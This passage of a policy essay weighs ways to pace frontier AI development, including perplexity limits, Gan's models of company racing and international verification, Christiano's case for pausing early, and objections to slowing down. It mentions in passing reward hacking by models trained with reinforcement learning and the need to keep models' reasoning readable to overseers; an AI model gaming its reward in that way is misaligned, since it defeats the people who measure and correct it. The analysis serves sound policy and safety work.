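- Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches them to solve problems and write code. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.
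- Developers could easily game it. The AI Futures Project gives a simple illustration in Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.
- Companies that could not improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, such as reward hacking.

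Pachocki acknowledges the first weakness and names others. Perplexity is a weak guide to specific dangers, its lowest possible value is unknown, and it is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own private code. Other companies would need the same text for a fair comparison, but once they had it they could train on it.

The pace of progress also affects how soon models would reach a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Models would reach a limit set 0.1 below the current loss in less than eight months at the new pace, compared with about four and a half years at the old one.

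Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI development. Pachocki intended the limit to work alongside other measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some that would track how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In Gan's model, a common rule would limit something close to the last of these.

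Someone outside the company needs to confirm all these measurements. METR could not publish much of the evidence behind its assessment of Anthropic. Evaluators enforcing a speed limit would at least need to show such evidence to a regulator.

### Why companies race

Companies that would all benefit from slowing down may still race, because each does better by speeding up no matter what the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position this way. Gan estimates how strong the pressure to race is.

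In Gan's model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. A company with a year's lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, instead of one in three. It therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger, since the other two companies bear the rest. It will accept another month of delay only if:

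V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is the cumulative hazard that a month's delay removes, N is the number of companies, and r is how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%, so a racing company accepts a month of delay only if V is at least that large. Under a common rule, nobody gains a lead by hurrying and all the danger counts, so a month of delay is worth accepting even if V is only 0.25%, which is 33 times smaller.

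Racing gives a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 6% under a common rule. The prize for arriving early explains most of that gap, though its share depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the prize first, the chance falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and the prize accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. When full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average is 44%, so the prize no longer explains most of the gap.

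These percentages come from the model, not from measurements of real companies. Gan chose κ so that the three companies would race at the assumed speed, which almost guarantees that the prize will be important. The calculation does show that impatience and shared danger alone would not produce such a fast race in the model.

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the slow pace and the others carry on as before, Gan's equations give a 61% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% if all three race. In the full model, the rivals slow down in response, but only part of the way. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold, because each could gain by breaking it.

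Amodei hopes to make safety competitive through a "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, other companies become interested in adopting it. This could spread practices that barely reduce a company's lead, such as admitting evaluators, but a company that slows down gives up the lead it is competing for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's effort to lead by example also encourages others to race to superintelligence.

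The companies' main joint commitment so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not limit speed. The chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed it on September 29. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties. Gan tests what audits could achieve by assuming that every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. But because speed is now less dangerous, the companies also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common pace, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

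Two other results matter for policy. Companies race less when there are fewer of them. With two companies, takeoff lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53%, while with four or five it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81%. If every company immediately published everything it learned about improving AI, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. But real companies would withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

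### Verification between countries

Governments face a similar problem. In Gan's second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leading country is six months ahead of its rival. If the leader stops alone, the rival takes about 12 months to catch up rather than six, because four-fifths of the rival's progress has been coming from the leader's discoveries and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. The leader can therefore pause alone for a short time without losing its whole lead, but not for a long time.

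If both countries pause, each has reason to cheat. An agreement holds only if inspectors can detect a secret advance early enough for the other side to respond. Plan A would have each country declare its computing power, train large models only in audited data centres, and open its research to scrutiny.

Growing computing power makes this harder. Even if both countries obey the agreement and the rival's AI doesn't improve, a secret project could catch up sooner if factories keep making chips. In Gan's example, the time it would need falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs. Below about 6.9 months, which the agreement reaches after 18.9 months, the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of cooperation.

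| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |

None of these comes close to Plan A's five years. The dates depend on assumed costs and on how much each government values winning, so they are not forecasts, but the direction is clear. The agreement weakens over time because the stock of chips grows, so a treaty that also limited chip production would last longer and leave less of an overhang.

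Countries have verified difficult agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons, and nearly every country took part in phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Advanced AI training needs many chips in large data centres, which inspectors can count, but better algorithms are much easier to hide. Inspections can also reveal secrets that a country needs for its security, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out.

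### Christiano's case for pausing early

Many people who favour pacing would wait to slow down until AI is more dangerous, when researchers would learn more from each month of study. Christiano argues that by then it may be too late to choose to slow down. In the November interview with Patel, he said that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets.

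A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might see its models going wrong and want to stop. But China may already have stolen the weights or the methods, in which case stopping would not halt the technology, and the company would have lost the lead it meant to use for safety. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that very powerful systems would leak or be stolen if a company delayed releasing them. He also doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice in time that things are going wrong.

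An early pause shortens a company's lead, but it can still increase the expected time for safety work if it makes theft much less likely. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and plans to use all of it for safety work just before superintelligence. If there is a 50% chance that somebody steals its methods first and erases the lead, the expected time for that work is three months. If pausing now used up two months of the lead but cut the chance of theft to 10%, the expected time would be 4 × 0.9, or 3.6 months. If the chance fell only to 30%, it would be 2.8 months, and the company would do better not to pause now.

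This is a strong objection to OpenAI's 2023 plan, which relied on companies slowing down together late in takeoff. Its weakness is that nobody knows how long good security would take, or whether it is possible against a determined government. A pause in algorithmic progress would also be hard to verify, because evaluators can count chips more easily than ideas. But security is useful under almost any plan. A country that pauses under a treaty also needs to know that its rival is not secretly running a stolen model.

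### The case against slowing down

A slower takeoff delays AI's benefits. Amodei, who supports pacing, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. But about eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. On this rough count, a year's delay is justified if it lowers that chance by more than 0.075 percentage points. People who think delay would not lower it at all should oppose the delay.

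The best-known objection is that a foreign rival would not slow down. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Gan's calculations give the objection some support. If the rival keeps racing, certain domestic limits reduce the leader's own risk but increase the world's, because the rival catches up just when AI is most dangerous. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's answer that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the government can slow China in other ways. Chip controls are the main one. This answer supports a delay of months better than a delay of years, and theft could erase the lead.

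Limits on AI could also concentrate power, because somebody has to decide who may train a powerful model. A government with that authority could favour its friends or keep the best systems for itself. A long pause might preserve the position of the companies that lead when it starts. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent concentrated power, yet in Gan's model the race becomes safer as companies leave it. Racing does not reliably spread power either, because a company or country that wins a very fast takeoff might gain an unbeatable advantage.

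Critics suspect the companies' motives as well. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Large companies can afford evaluators and risk assessments whose cost might ruin a small competitor. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is dangerous and that regulation can help, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown.

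A company that sincerely feared catastrophe and one that wanted to protect its lead would both ask for a common rule, so the request alone is not enough to establish the motive. The details are better evidence. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and neither obviously protects Anthropic. A government that shared Karpf's worry could set the limits itself, pay the evaluators and exempt small developers who are far from the frontier.

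Finally, the danger may not be near. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and the best public models still fall short of a good employee in Epoch AI's tests. If superintelligence is 15 years away, a pause now would mean giving up a lot to give researchers more time with the wrong systems. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been the same mistake. This is a good argument against an immediate halt, but a much weaker one against the July letter, whose signatories wanted tools that governments could leave unused. A government that waited for proof of danger before building those tools might not have time to finish them.

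### Which research to start now

A planned slowdown changes the calculation that opened the comparison of research agendas. On the shorter forecast in that invented example, the quick agenda cut risk by 3.8 points and the slow one by 1.9. If a pause were certain to extend the two-year wait to seven years, the slow agenda would cut risk by 3.7 points, almost as much as the quick one. If a pause could extend the wait to 20 years, as MIRI might hope, a 27% chance that the pause succeeds would be enough to put the slow agenda ahead. The short waits that companies have adopted would barely affect the ranking.

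Some research is valuable because it makes a slowdown possible. Inspectors need ways to confirm what a data centre is doing without seeing its secrets. Evaluators need measures of ability that companies can't game, and companies need better protection for their model weights. All of this has to exist before a pause begins, as do the tests that would decide when the pause can end. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. Without trusted tests, a limit would either stay in place indefinitely or be abandoned under commercial pressure.

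The form of the slowdown also affects which alignment research is most useful. A 60-day waiting period favours audits that a team can finish in that time, so researchers should prepare the tools and questions before the new model exists. A pause of several years would make detailed interpretability more attractive, because the models would not go out of date while people studied them. A limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which would make research on reward hacking and on keeping models' reasoning readable more valuable.
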